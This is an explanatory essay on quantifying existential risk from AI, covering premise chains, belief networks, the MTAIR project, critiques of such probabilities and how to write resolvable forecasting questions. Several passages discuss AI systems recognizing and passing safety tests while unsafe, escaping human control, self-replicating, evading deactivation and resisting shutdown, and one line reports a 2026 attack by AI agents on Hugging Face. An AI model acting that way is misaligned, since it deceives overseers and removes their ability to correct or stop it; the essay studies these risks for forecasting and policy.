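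The nomination alone doesn't prove that 2% was wrong, since unlikely things happen. The comparison in March is better evidence, though imperfect because traders had by then also seen months of polls and results. It suggests that Silver estimated the last stages without imagining how strong a candidate who had passed the first four would be. According to Arbital, even people who know they should condition on the earlier stages don't revise their beliefs enough when they only imagine the surprise. They also avoid extreme probabilities, and a motivated skeptic can keep adding stages.

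Soares applied this objection to Carlsmith. Someone who tries to look reasonably uncertain will give each of n premises about 50%, so the total will be near 1 in 2ⁿ whatever the subject, or about 1.5% for six premises and 12.5% for three. Carlsmith's 5% lies between the two, and Soares worried that it came mostly from the format. When he checked his own numbers for the same effect, he got 77% on a three-premise version from Carlsmith's appendix but 69% when he quickly filled in all six premises, although he had meant to describe the same beliefs.

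The disempowerment premise shows why conditioning is difficult. Soares gave it 95%. He thought few AI systems would be capable enough to do a trillion dollars of damage but not capable enough to kill everyone, so a world that reached the fourth premise would nearly always reach the fifth. He also doubted that governments would respond well to a narrow escape, since a pandemic that cost trillions hadn't led them to ban research that makes viruses more dangerous. Carlsmith replied that much smaller nuclear accidents, such as Chernobyl and Three Mile Island, had provoked strong reactions. But he partly accepted Soares's point about capability and considered raising his own number for disempowerment. The superforecasters gave this premise 5%. Some may have pictured today's world rather than one in which people had already failed to prevent a trillion-dollar disaster, but a forecaster could condition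 correctly and still expect people to recover.

Carlsmith had anticipated the general objection and gave two replies. The first is that some conclusions do require many things to happen. If someone predicts that you will win the lottery and soon afterwards be struck by lightning while a shark eats you, you should multiply the probabilities. A good chain has as many premises as the argument needs. The second reply, which he also made in the online discussion *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, is that leaving a claim undivided can hide how many separate things it requires.

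Kaufman (2016), in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, defended the method because Yudkowsky had called one of Kaufman's chains a ridiculous and egregious example of the fallacy. The chain estimated the chance that cryonics would work, meaning that someone could freeze Kaufman's body after death and a later society could revive him. Kaufman replied that he had made every step conditional on the earlier ones and could see only one realistic route from freezing to revival. He added that people routinely estimate how many potential customers will buy by multiplying the share who complete each step of the sales process, and that this works better than guessing the total. He also argued that two bad examples can't show whether the method helps or hurts on average.

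The comparison with sales helps AI forecasters less than it seems to. A company can count how many people complete each step and correct its estimates, but forecasters can't do the same because nobody has seen a world reach Carlsmith's fourth premise. There is also little evidence on how much the number of premises affects the final estimate. Carlsmith's three-premise version also came to about 5%, but he had deliberately kept the two versions consistent, and he didn't think the exercise did much to remove the bias. Soares's 8-point difference comes from one person's quick guesses. Researchers could learn more by randomly giving forecasters a three-premise or a six-premise version of the same argument.

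### Routes outside the chain

A chain describes one way for the conclusion to come true. Suppose Vera writes a chain with two premises, that testing gives no warning (30%) and that a catastrophe then follows (24%). The product is 7.2%, but her probability of catastrophe is 10%. The chain leaves out the worlds in which testing does give a warning and a catastrophe happens anyway, which contribute the other 2.8% (0.70 × 0.04). The same chain gives Otto about 0.5%, half of his 1%, so their estimates appear to differ by a factor of 14 instead of 10.

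Carlsmith acknowledges that his total is a lower bound, even for power-seeking AI. Someone might deploy a dangerous system by accident, or build one out of scientific curiosity without a strong incentive to. He would add a percentage point or two for such cases. His total also excludes catastrophes in which people misuse AI or AI systems do terrible harm without seeking power. Lifland, whose chain of premises came to 30%, put the risk of any existential catastrophe involving AI at 35% to 40%.

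Soares also thought that the chain of premises missed some routes to catastrophe. Carlsmith doubted that these routes account for more than half the probability, because nearly every story about power-seeking AI involves enormous damage and people losing control. His reasoning seems right for the last three premises. A catastrophe could more easily happen without the second and third being true, since a careless company could cause one even if alignment were easy.

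Adding routes to catastrophe can inflate the estimated probability, just as adding premises can shrink it. Someone might list ten independent ways for AI to cause a catastrophe and hesitate to put any of them below 10%. If each gets 10%, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%. A long list of routes therefore needs as much scrutiny as a long list of premises.

### A chain for survival

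Carlsmith restated his argument in positive terms in case people find it more respectable to give low probabilities to alarming claims. Using the three-premise version, the chance of avoiding catastrophe is the chance that the first premise fails, or that it holds and the second fails, or that both hold and the third fails:

0.35 + 0.65 × 0.65 + 0.65 × 0.35 × 0.80 ≈ 0.95

This might help with the framing, but Soares replied that it doesn't answer his objection. Catastrophe still needs every premise to be true, so someone who gives each premise 50% would still get a high chance of survival, 7 in 8 with three premises and 63 in 64 with six.

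Soares proposed turning the structure around as well as the wording. In his example, humanity survives to 2070 only if all of these are true:

- There are at least 20 years to prepare.
- The technical problem of alignment is fairly easy.
- AI researchers take alignment seriously and deal with it competently.

Someone trying to be suitably uncertain might put these three at 50%, 75% and 60%. (Soares used these numbers only to illustrate the method, not as his own estimates.) The product is 22.5%, which seems to leave a 77.5% chance of catastrophe.

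Carlsmith found the example helpful but didn't accept that survival needs all three. People might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a research community that wasn't very competent might still solve an easy problem. This is the same objection about missing routes, except that the missing routes here lead to survival.

The two chains are most useful together. Suppose someone accepts both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the 22.5% for survival. Every future ends in one or the other, but the two figures add up to only 27.5%. The remaining 72.5% covers futures that neither chain describes, such as one where APS systems arrive within ten years and are easy to align. Carlsmith would count most of those futures as survival, and Soares would count most as catastrophe. So a large part of their disagreement may be about what happens by default when some things go right and others go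 wrong.

Lifland made a related complaint in his review. He thought asking how a catastrophe could happen, rather than what it would take to reach safety, leads people to underrate the problem of having many AI developers. Even if one careful company builds a safe system, others can still build dangerous ones.

### Checking a chain before using it

Three checks catch many of these problems, and one person can do all of them in an afternoon.

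1. Reverse the chain. Write down what would have to go right for people to avoid a catastrophe, and estimate each item given the earlier ones, preferably on another day and without looking at the first set of numbers. If the two totals don't add up to 100%, describe a few of the futures that are missing from both and decide how each one ends. If they add up to more than 100%, at least one of the estimates is wrong.

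2. Compare the total with a direct estimate, written down before starting on the chain. Kokotajlo's premises multiply to 44%, but his overall estimate was 65%. No single premise can explain the difference, because even raising his lowest one from 75% to 100% would bring the product only to 58%. He must have been underrating several premises or counting other routes. The direct estimate can also be the one at fault. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* objected that a 5% risk means being about 95% sure that there will be no such disaster, which seemed "an awful lot of confidence". A person with that reaction should go through the premises and find which number looks wrong once the earlier ones are true. It may help to write a short news report from the world in which they have come true, including what governments and companies have already tried, and then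 estimate the next premise as a reader of that report.

3. Add a premise for other routes. For each premise, ask how a catastrophe could still happen if that one were false, then estimate the chance of a catastrophe given that at least one premise fails:

P(catastrophe) = P(all premises true) + P(at least one false) × P(catastrophe | at least one false)

Carlsmith's extra percentage point or two implies that the last term is roughly 1% to 2%, counting only power-seeking AI. If it were 10%, the other routes would contribute more than the chain itself, and the first step would be to write a second chain for the most likely of them. Premises can also share a cause, such as how competent governments are, and a belief network can represent that directly.

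## Belief networks and influence diagrams

When two premises in a chain have the same cause, people have to work out its effect in their heads. A belief network, also called a Bayesian network, includes that cause in the calculation. Each node represents an uncertain claim, and an arrow from one node to another means the second claim's probability depends on the first. The nodes that point to a claim are its parents, usually its direct causes. Each claim has a table giving its probability for every combination of its parents' values, and a claim without parents needs only one number. The arrows can't form a loop. To find the probability of a complete set of values, you multiply each claim's probability given its parents' values.

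### One hidden cause behind two premises

Suppose a catastrophe requires two failures: testing gives no warning, and people then fail to contain the system. If someone gives each failure a 50% chance and the two are independent, the chance of both is 25%.

Now suppose both depend on whether AI companies are racing each other, which is 50% likely. In a race, each failure has a 90% chance, and without one, each has a 10% chance. Each failure is still 50% likely overall, but the chance of both is much higher:

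P(both) = 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.41

A failure of testing is evidence of a race. Learning that testing failed raises the chance of a race from 50% to 90%, which raises the chance of failed containment from 50% to 82%. Someone who filled in a premise chain perfectly would write 50% and 82% and get 41%, the same as the network, but the network calculates the 82% so that they don't have to guess it. With six premises that all depend on the race in this way, assuming independence would give a 1.6% chance that all six hold, while the right answer is 27%.

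A common cause can also make two failures less likely to occur together. If a race made one failure 90% likely and the other 10% likely, and the absence of a race reversed those probabilities, the chance of both would be only 9%.

A network can also change where a disagreement appears to be. Suppose one person thinks a race is 90% likely, another thinks it is 10% likely, and they agree on everything else. The first person would put the chance of both failures at 73%, and the second would put it at 9%. In the network, they differ only on the probability of a race. In a premise chain, they would seem to disagree about both premises, with estimates of 82% and 18% for the first premise, and 89% and 50% for the second given the first.

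### Reasoning backwards from a test

Networks can also reason from an effect to its causes. Suppose an AI system has a 50% chance of being safe and, independently, a 50% chance of being able to recognize tests. The table for a clean test result might look like this:

| Is the system safe? | Can it recognize tests? | Chance of a clean result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yes | Yes | 100% |
| Yes | No | 100% |
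| No | Yes | 90% |
| No | No | 10% |

A clean result raises the chance that the system is safe from 50% to 67%. If the testers then learn that the system can recognize tests, the chance drops to 53%, because that ability could also explain the result. If they learn that it can't, the chance rises to 91%. Vera and Otto can use this to see why they read the same clean test so differently.

The table has four rows because it covers two yes-or-no causes. Adding a third, such as whether the testers had enough time, would double the rows, because each existing row would need one number for "yes" and another for "no". A claim with k such causes therefore needs 2ᵏ numbers. Three causes need 8 and ten need 1,024, far more than anyone can estimate with care.

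A network still needs far fewer numbers than a list of every possible future. Twenty yes-or-no claims can combine in more than a million ways, but if none has more than three parents, 160 numbers are enough. Fewer numbers are needed because the modeler leaves out some arrows. Each missing arrow is also an assumption, and it is easy to overlook because the diagram doesn't show it.

### Adding decisions and values

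An influence diagram adds two kinds of node to a belief network. A decision node holds the options someone can choose from, and a value node gives each outcome a score. Suppose an existential catastrophe counts as a loss of 100 units and a pause in AI training as a loss of 5. Suppose also, for simplicity, that a pause is certain to prevent the catastrophe. Without a pause, Vera expects to lose 10 units (10% of 100) and Otto expects to lose 1. So Vera should choose the pause and Otto shouldn't. These values would also explain the 5% threshold they used when they looked for a double crux.

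An arrow from a claim to a decision means that the person will know whether the claim is true before choosing. If Vera could first find out whether W is true, she would skip the pause if it was, with an expected loss of 4 units, and accept the pause if it wasn't, with a loss of 5. Her expected loss would fall from 5 to 4.3 (0.70 × 4 + 0.30 × 5), so a reliable answer is worth up to 0.7 units to her. The same calculation gives Otto about 0.3. A belief network alone would show that W affects their estimates, but not how much a reliable answer is worth to them.

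A value node can also reveal a disagreement unrelated to forecasting. If Otto thinks a pause would do 15 units of harm by delaying new medicines, he could adopt all of Vera's probabilities and still oppose the pause.

### What the MTAIR project built

The Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) project aimed to turn the Cottier–Shah diagram into a model that could calculate probabilities. Daniel Eth, David Manheim and Aryeh Englander led it, at first with a year of funding from the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory and later with grants. In July 2021 the team began publishing a preliminary map as a series. *Modeling Transformative AI Risk (MTAIR)*, the introduction to the series, says the team hoped to use readers' comments as a form of expert input.

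The map centers on high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which the team regards as a precursor to AI that transforms society. It consists of modules, each with its own nodes and arrows:

| Part of the map | What its modules cover |
| --- | --- |
| Inputs | Progress in hardware, AI and neuroscience; competition to build HLMI; lessons from analogies such as human evolution |
| Development | Possible routes to HLMI; whether abilities will jump suddenly; whether training will produce systems that pursue goals of their own |
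| Safety research | What different research programs could achieve, and which risks they would reduce |
| Outcomes | Misaligned HLMI; a takeover by one system or coalition; a gradual loss of control |

The outcomes depend partly on how people try to prevent misalignment. They could align a system before they build it or correct its behavior as they go. W matters mainly to the second approach, because people can't correct a problem they haven't noticed.

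The team drew the map in Analytica, a program for building influence diagrams and running calculations. An arrow in the map means that information about one claim should change the probability of another, whether or not the first causes the second. The software made it harder for others to build on the work, because the free version could edit only small models and the full license was expensive.

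In 2021 the team's map had no probabilities, and its plans to turn the map into a quantitative model were at an early stage. The team wanted to collect probabilities from experts, let users replace them with their own, and run thousands of random simulations to estimate when HLMI might arrive or how likely each catastrophe was. Users would then be able to test decisions, such as by checking how the benefits of a research program would change if hardware improved faster. The project's summary report, *Modeling Transformative AI Risks (MTAIR) Project* (2022), describes an "initial software-based implementation" that can take in probability estimates.

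### Why the expert numbers didn't follow

*Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* explains why the team didn't start by asking experts for numbers. Experts use terms like HLMI in different ways, and some reject the concept, so their answers to "When will HLMI arrive?" might not be comparable. People who don't worry about a risk may also be unable to give useful answers about it because they don't know the terms. An average would then mostly represent people who were already worried.

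The team therefore began with pile sorting, a technique from anthropology and sociology. A participant groups cards bearing terms from AI safety as they see fit and explains each choice. The team hoped to learn which concepts experts shared before asking them for probabilities. It tried this only among its own members and hadn't worked out how to summarize the results except in long written discussions. The leading researchers it most wanted to consult also had very little time.

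The team wasn't sure that the numbers would be worth having. It thought the map itself might be more useful, and it made the next steps depend on readers' feedback. There seem to be no published expert probabilities for the full map, and no later explanation from the team. Its stated reasons explain the slow start, and the size of the map probably added to the difficulty. A network of dozens of claims can need hundreds of conditional probabilities, and each expert would have to understand the whole structure before giving any of them.

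When project members did use expert numbers, they took them from Open Philanthropy's existing reviews of Carlsmith's premise chain.

### Three successors

| | Analytica model | Forum model | Meyer's system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What it represents | Carlsmith's chain, plus broader arguments about the risk | A network of eleven claims | The argument in whatever text the user supplies |
| Where the numbers come from | Carlsmith's reviewers and the user | Published estimates and the creator's own judgment | A language model's reading of the text |
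| What it produces | A distribution of probabilities of catastrophe | A probability for each year | A belief network |

#### The spread among experts

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes an Analytica model with about 150 objects. For each of Carlsmith's six premises, the model fits a second-order distribution (a probability distribution over probabilities) to the reviewers' answers. It does the fit on the log-odds scale, which keeps every value between 0% and 100%. The model then draws a value at random for each premise, multiplies the six values, and repeats the process many times. Half of the resulting risk estimates are below 1%, and a tenth are above 15%.

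The model draws each premise independently, so a simulated expert may combine Kokotajlo's view of timelines with Thorstad's view of alignment. Real people's answers tend to be correlated, because someone who expects developers to be careless will give higher probabilities to several premises. This may partly explain why the simulated experts are more optimistic than the real ones. Half of the simulated experts have totals below 1%, while half of the twelve actual reviewers gave totals above 2%.

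When the model's builders widen the distributions around Carlsmith's own numbers, the median risk drops from 5% to about 0.75%. They explain that this doesn't mean the risk falls as people become less certain. For example, if two independent premises are each equally likely to deserve a probability of 10% or 90%, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is 25%, the same as 50% times 50%. A person who wants a single probability for a decision should use the mean, which independent uncertainty doesn't change.

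Dependence does change it:

E[xy] = E[x] × E[y] + cov(x, y)

Here x and y are the two premises' probabilities, E is the mean, and the covariance (cov) measures how far x and y rise and fall together. In the race example, the covariance is 0.16, which accounts for the difference between 25% and 41%. The Analytica model sets the covariance to zero, although its builders say it probably isn't zero. If it is mostly positive, the model's mean is too low. The model represents the spread of opinion in detail but leaves out the common causes, which were the main reason to prefer a network to a chain.

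#### A network inside a simulation

The second successor, a model posted to an online forum, does represent common causes. Its creator, who specializes in modeling complex inferences rather than in AI, organized the claims like the case against a murder suspect. To cause a catastrophe, a misaligned system needs means, motive and opportunity. It also has to exist, and people need an incentive to build and use it.

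In this network, for example, a viable design makes it more likely both that a system will have misaligned goals and that it will be able to escape human control. The table for misaligned goals gives a probability of 80% if there is a viable design and its user doesn't understand the surroundings it will operate in, 60% if the user does understand them, and 0% if there is no viable design. Another claim, that users won't be able to understand a system's full capabilities, is close to the opposite of W and gets 50% by 2070.

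The network's creator built a simulation around it that varies these numbers within set margins and recalculates the answer 10,000 times for each year. It gives a 1.7% chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI by 2070 (plus or minus 1.25 points) and 6.5% by 2100 (plus or minus 4.3). Colors in the tables distinguish entries that follow from logic, entries based on existing research, and placeholders that nobody has studied properly. More modelers should color-code their entries this way, so that readers can see which numbers to challenge first.

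Publishing the structure also makes mistakes easier to find. The model gives a 65% chance that enough affordable computing power will exist by 2070, and a 65% chance that there will be a viable design by then. These two claims have no common cause in the network, so the chance of both is 42%. But Carlsmith, whom the creator cites, gave 65% to the whole claim that people could build such systems at an affordable price. The model appears to count the same doubt twice, which would lower the final estimate by about a third.

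#### Networks extracted from texts

Drawing a network by hand can take weeks. *Automating the Modelling of Transformative Artificial Intelligence Risks* (Meyer, 2025), a master's thesis, describes a system that uses language models to build one in minutes. A language model first turns a text into an outline of claims and the links between them, which a person can inspect. The system then obtains a probability for each claim given its parent claims and combines these into a network.

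In an appendix titled *The Validation Frontier*, Meyer reports an F1 score of about 0.75 to 0.80 for extracting the structure of well-organized arguments. F1 combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of real items that the system found. If a text contains 20 links and the system extracts 20, of which 16 are correct, its score is 0.80. Performance was about 20% worse on informal blog posts than on academic papers, which is a problem because much of the AI risk debate takes place on blogs.

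The extracted probabilities were within 15 percentage points of expert estimates in 70% of cases, which is too imprecise for a long argument. If six premises each have a probability of 60%, the product is 4.7%. Estimates that were all 15 points too high would give 18%, and estimates that were all 15 points too low would give 0.8%. Errors in different directions would partly cancel out, but in 30% of cases the error was larger than 15 points.

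The comparison with human readers was also small. Johannes Meyer and Jelena Meyer independently extracted one paper's argument by hand, according to another appendix, *Bucknall Case Study*. The system's main demonstration used Carlsmith's report, which is unusually easy to analyze because it numbers its premises and gives a probability for each. Meyer calls the validation "preliminary". At this level of accuracy, the system can produce a first draft for the text's author to correct, but its final probability is not reliable.

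### Narayanan and Kapoor's objection

All of these models multiply guessed numbers. In 2024 Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments shouldn't base policy on such numbers. They reissued the essay in October 2026 with a new preface. They warn that these probabilities, unlike almost every other forecast policymakers see, are "not the result of a validated model or method". They don't object to forecasting in general, and Narayanan advises the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel.

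A forecaster can try to justify a probability to a skeptic by counting similar events in the past, as car insurers do. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that no past events are similar enough to extinction from AI for this to work. People have suggested animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution as comparisons, but neither shows how likely anyone is to build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

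A forecaster could also deduce the probability from a reliable theory. Scientists can partly do this for asteroid impacts, because asteroids are purely physical systems, but there is no comparable theory of AI and the people who build it. Without past cases or a theory, the forecaster has only personal judgment. Narayanan and Kapoor think that when a policy would burden people, as restricting the open release of AI models would, personal judgment isn't enough to justify it to them.

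The objection applies strongly to belief networks because a network can look like a theory. The calculation from the tables to the answer is sound, but someone has to fill in the tables. Adding nodes makes the model look more thorough but also makes it depend on more guesses.

This objection is weaker against using a network to find cruxes. Vera's 70% for W may be a poor estimate but still accurately reflect what she thinks, which is all she and Otto need to find out why they disagree. The problem arises when someone presents the network's result as the actual risk.

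In *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks*, the MTAIR team also replies that any decision about AI already relies on implicit probabilities, so people should state them. That is a good reason for officials to examine their own assumptions, but it doesn't answer Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaint that the public has been given no reason to accept those assumptions.

### Reporting belief and plausibility separately

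In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (2026), Andrew Lohn of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) proposes a different remedy. He thinks a single probability hides how much of an estimate comes from ignorance. In his simplest example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank, and you don't know what is on the other three.

- Belief is the strength of the evidence for a star. One side in six definitely has one, so Belief is 1/6, or 17%.
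- Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against a star. Two sides are definitely blank, so Plausibility is 4/6, or 67%.
- Lohn's estimate of the probability is 1/3, or 33%, because one of the three sides you have seen has a star.

The gap between 17% and 67% comes from the three unseen sides. If you turned them over, Belief, Plausibility and probability would all be equal. Getting 33% requires the extra assumption that the unseen sides resemble the seen ones. Someone who thought each unseen side was equally likely to be blank or starred would say 42%.

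For AI risk, Lohn would ask experts for three numbers that add up to one: certainty that a catastrophe will happen (C), certainty that it won't (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is 1 − N, and his formula for the probability of a catastrophe is C / (C + N).

Lohn applies this to a study in which a concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 25% and a skeptical group put it at 0.1%. The concerned group's three numbers could be 0.0005, 0.0015 and 0.998, and the skeptics' could be 0.0005, 0.4995 and 0.5. Both groups would then see equally little evidence that a catastrophe will happen, and the 250-fold gap would come from the skeptics seeing much stronger evidence against one. He says this is only a mathematical possibility, since nobody asked the two groups the extra questions.

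Vera could ask Otto those questions about W. His 95% might mean that he has strong evidence and almost no ignorance (0.95, 0.05, 0), or that he has seen only a little evidence, nearly all of it favorable (0.19, 0.01, 0.80). In the second case, a few new experiments could change his mind, and the two should probably look at some before arguing further.

The method becomes less clear when someone combines several experts' estimates. Lohn gives the example of one expert who is 15% certain of catastrophe and another who is 20% certain. If both assign the remainder to ignorance, their combined Belief is 32%. If both assign it to no catastrophe, the combined Belief is 4.2% under one standard rule and 3% under another. Lohn calls this variety of rules and results an important shortcoming. He also accepts that Belief and Plausibility are still attempts to put numbers on something nobody can measure.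 His proposal therefore partly answers Narayanan and Kapoor, since it makes a guess look less like a measurement but doesn't validate it.

### What modelers concede

The people who build risk models largely accept the point about validation. In *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), including Lohn, report on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly on AI-assisted cyberattacks and weapons and on some kinds of loss of control. They write that nobody can show a risk model is valid without checking it against outcomes, but that waiting for these outcomes would defeat the model's purpose.

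They suggest some partial substitutes. A modeler can vary each input to see whether the result changes much, check whether the same inputs stay important when different experts supply the numbers, or test one part of a model separately. Several teams could also build different models and compare them. If the models give different estimates of the risk but the same safety measure reduces it most in all of them, the comparison is still useful to a decision-maker.

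These checks are worth doing, but they test a model's consistency more than its accuracy. Agreement between models is also weaker evidence when they share sources. The Analytica model and the forum model are both based partly on Carlsmith, so similar results from them wouldn't be independent confirmation.

Jackson and colleagues also describe problems specific to networks. Most current risk models assume that their inputs are independent, which the authors say is rarely justified. Accounting for dependence is hard because the number of pairs that could be related grows quickly, from 10 with five inputs to 45 with ten. An ordinary network also can't represent feedback. For example, systems might learn to recognize tests, testers might improve the tests in response, and systems might then learn to recognize the new ones. A modeler can represent this by giving each year its own nodes, but that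 requires many more numbers.

Workshop participants doubted that the extra detail was worth it when the data are so poor. Jakub Krys, another co-author, has defended detailed models in an online discussion. In his experience, experts give better estimates when a model breaks the risk into narrow questions than when they are asked about the risk as a whole. He acknowledges that whether a model can reliably combine the narrow answers into an overall risk is a separate question. Researchers could test both on events whose outcomes will soon be known, by asking one group of experts for a direct forecast and another for the probabilities in a small network.

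*Quantitative AI Risk Assessment* describes nine models of cyberattacks that use AI, each of which begins with an estimate of the risk without AI. Cyberattacks are a good place to start because they happen often enough to compare at least parts of these models with actual events, even though the records are incomplete.

### Has a network changed a decision or found a crux?

There seems to be no documented case in which a belief network changed a decision about existential risk from AI. The best precedent is a long dispute over what to do with old oil platforms off Santa Barbara, which the Analytica model's builders describe in *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk*. The 22 organizations involved included environmental groups, oil companies, fishermen and government agencies. After a model turned the discussion toward specific assumptions and options, 20 of them agreed on the same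 plan, and California made it law.

The result is impressive, but it comes from people who advocate such models, and nobody knows what the organizations would have agreed on without a model. The organizations also had a definite choice about existing structures, and people could study many of the consequences. Governments deciding whether to slow AI development have no similarly short list of options, and they disagree about the most basic consequences.

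The networks haven't found a new crux between people either. The core of the Analytica model is Carlsmith's six premises, so comparing two reviewers premise by premise finds the same disagreements with less work. The creator of the forum model points to a neglected claim, that the systems around an AI will be vulnerable enough for it to cause a catastrophe. In the model, this has a 20% probability by 2070, and the creator strongly recommends more research on it. But one person filled in that whole network, so it can't show where two people differ. Meyer's system could compare the networks behind two writers' texts, but at its present accuracy many of the differences it found would come from extraction errors.

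For now, a network is most useful when it is small and two people fill it in together, after a premise chain has shown that they disagree about several related things.

1. Start with the chain. Add a node only if it affects at least two of the premises, or if it represents evidence that both people expect to see.
2. Give each claim no more than three parents.
3. Each person fills in the tables alone, then checks the result against a direct estimate, as with a premise chain.
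4. Swap one table at a time and record how far the result moves.

Vera and Otto can do the last step with just two nodes, W and catastrophe. If Otto adopts Vera's probability for W, his estimate rises only to 3.5%, as before. If he instead adopts her probabilities of catastrophe with and without a warning, it rises to 5%. If he adopts both, it rises to 10%, which is her estimate.

Unlike in a premise chain, W's share of the gap depends on the order of the swaps. On a logarithmic scale, W accounts for 54% of the gap if Otto changes it first and 30% if he changes it second. The average over the possible orders, called the Shapley value, is 42%. Vera and Otto should write down the range as well as the average, because they should discuss testing next if the share is 54%, but what happens after a warning if it is 30%.

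## Turning a crux into a question that can be resolved

If Vera and Otto decide to work on testing next, they will need a more precise version of W, the claim that dangerous autonomy would show up in testing before it caused a catastrophe. W has no date, and people could argue for years about what counts as "dangerous" or "show up". Operationalizing a claim like this means rewriting it as a question with a date, a threshold and a way to settle the answer. The written rules for settling the answer are the question's resolution criteria.

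### Writing the question

1. Name an event. "AI systems become hard to control" describes a gradual change that nobody can put a date on. "An independent tester reports that a system resisted shutdown" either happens or doesn't.
2. Set a threshold, such as a number of systems, a success rate or an amount of damage. Ask each person for the lowest figure that would change their estimate of the risk.
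3. Set a date that gives the event time to happen but comes early enough for someone to use the answer.
4. Name a source that both people would believe, and a substitute in case it stops publishing.
5. Name a judge for unclear cases, and let both people choose.
6. Try the wording on odd cases. Each person writes down alone whether each case would count, and then they compare answers. If they differ, they change the wording and try again.

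People often skip the last step and find the odd cases later. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2023 project in which the Forecasting Research Institute had worried and skeptical participants forecast dozens of questions about AI. One question was whether AI would cause two disasters of increasing size by 2030. Weeks after the project began, the organizers added that a terrorist's use of AI to build a much deadlier bioweapon would count, but drones in the war in Ukraine wouldn't, because similar violence could have happened without AI. Six days later they added that "damage" didn't include a fall in a company's market value, so anyone who had been counting stock market crashes had been forecasting a different question.

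The choice of judge can also affect whether both sides care about the answer. Another of the project's questions was whether a theoretical solution to the alignment problem would exist by 2030, according to experts chosen by the worried side. A "yes" would have cut the median worried participant's estimate of the risk from 25% to 2%, but left the median skeptic's at 0.1%. For a question about American AI policy, the organizers instead planned a panel with equal numbers of forecasters recommended by each side, which is a better model.

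The answer to a question that begins with "if" may not show whether a policy helps. Suppose Vera and Otto ask how likely a catastrophe is if governments pause AI training. Governments are more likely to pause after something frightening happens, so a careful forecaster could give a higher risk with a pause than without one, even if they believe that pauses help. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, describe the same problem with mask mandates, which governments are more likely to impose when many people are dying. They recommend asking forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and that nothing else changes.

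### The ARC Evals question

One of the institute's questions, about METR (formerly ARC Evals), comes close to W. METR tests whether advanced AI systems could cause catastrophic harm. An appendix to Rosenberg and colleagues' report gives the question's resolution criteria, and the last column of the table below lists some points those criteria leave open.

| Part | What the criteria specify | What they leave open |
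| --- | --- | --- |
| Event | METR or a similar project concludes that state-of-the-art AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade deactivation "in the wild" | Whether a single system must be able to do all three |
| Threshold | The abilities are effective by the evaluating project's own standards, in real conditions or close simulations | How often a system must succeed |
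| Date | December 31, 2030 | Nothing important |
| Source | Credible evidence, such as research papers, official reports or reliable news | What to do with a heavily qualified finding |
| Judge | Open Philanthropy researchers, or a similar group, decide which projects are similar; if projects disagree, a panel works out what most of them believe | Who sits on the panel |

This is far more precise than most claims in the debate, but people were still unsure what it covered. One online commenter on the study couldn't tell whether evading deactivation meant keeping spare copies running with ordinary commercial providers or breaking into secured private computing centers. The commenter thought breaking in would be much harder than anything else on the list. One of the worried participants also said their forecast varied "massively" with what exactly would count as resisting shutdown.

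To count as able to replicate, a system only needs to produce a detailed plan that would work, but it must actually be able to get the resources and avoid the shutdown.

The institute also asked a shorter version of the question, on which participants spent about ten minutes instead of an hour. The median worried participant gave 40% on the short version and 25% on the long one, while the median skeptic gave 1% on both. The long version is easier to satisfy in that findings from projects other than METR also count, but it also specifies how realistic the tests must be. With only 11 people on each side, nobody can tell whether the wording or the extra time caused the drop. A 15-point drop is large compared with many of the disagreements that such questions are supposed to measure.

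For Vera and Otto, the bigger problem is that the question combines what AI systems can do with what testers find:

| | Testers report dangerous autonomy | Testers don't report it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems have it | "Yes": the warning came | "No": testing missed the danger |
| Systems don't have it | "Yes", by mistake | "No": there was nothing to find |

The answer could be "no" in the future Vera fears most or in one where systems aren't dangerous yet. To test W itself, she and Otto need a second question, such as whether, by the same date, an AI system acting without authorization will do at least $100 million of damage using an ability that no published evaluation had reported. A "yes" would count against W without anyone having to wait for an existential catastrophe.

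The ultimate question needs the same scrutiny. The institute defined an existential catastrophe as human extinction, or a collapse that keeps the world economy below $1 trillion a year or the population below one million for at least a million years. If AI systems permanently took all power from people but left a billion of them alive and fairly prosperous, the answer would be "no". One online commenter on the study thought human extinction was perhaps a fifth as likely as extremely bad outcomes from AI. At that ratio, two people with the same expectations could answer 4% and 20% if one applied the definition strictly and the other counted any extremely bad outcome.

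### One "yes", several events

Even people who agree on whether the criteria have been met may imagine very different events leading to the same answer. One worried participant would have raised their risk estimate by 10 percentage points after a "yes" to the ARC Evals question, because it would mean dangerous systems were arriving sooner. Another would have become slightly less worried, because it would show that the evaluations were good enough to reveal the behavior. Others thought the two effects might cancel out.

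Nearly all the skeptics who would have changed their estimates would have raised them. The participant called James had a different outlook. He said that the abilities might exist only in a weak, "Yes, but only barely" form, that a system could have them without using them outside a test, and that a "yes" would probably make people work harder on safety.

Suppose Vera and Otto agree that the risk would be 5% after a weak demonstration and 30% after a strong one. Otto thinks a "yes" would have a 90% chance of coming from a weak demonstration, so if he learned only that the answer was "yes", his estimate would be 7.5%. Vera thinks the chance is 50%, so hers would be 17.5%. They disagree about how strong the demonstration would be, although the gap could look like a disagreement about what it would imply. They can fix this by splitting the question in two, with a separate threshold for each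 kind of demonstration.

Imaginary news reports, which can help with premise chains, also work for checking a question. Each person writes a report for the day the question resolves "yes". If the reports describe different events, the question isn't finished.

### Do the 2026 incidents count?

The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents sounds like what the ARC Evals question was about, but the attack alone doesn't meet the question's criteria, which require METR or a similar project to reach a conclusion about all three abilities.

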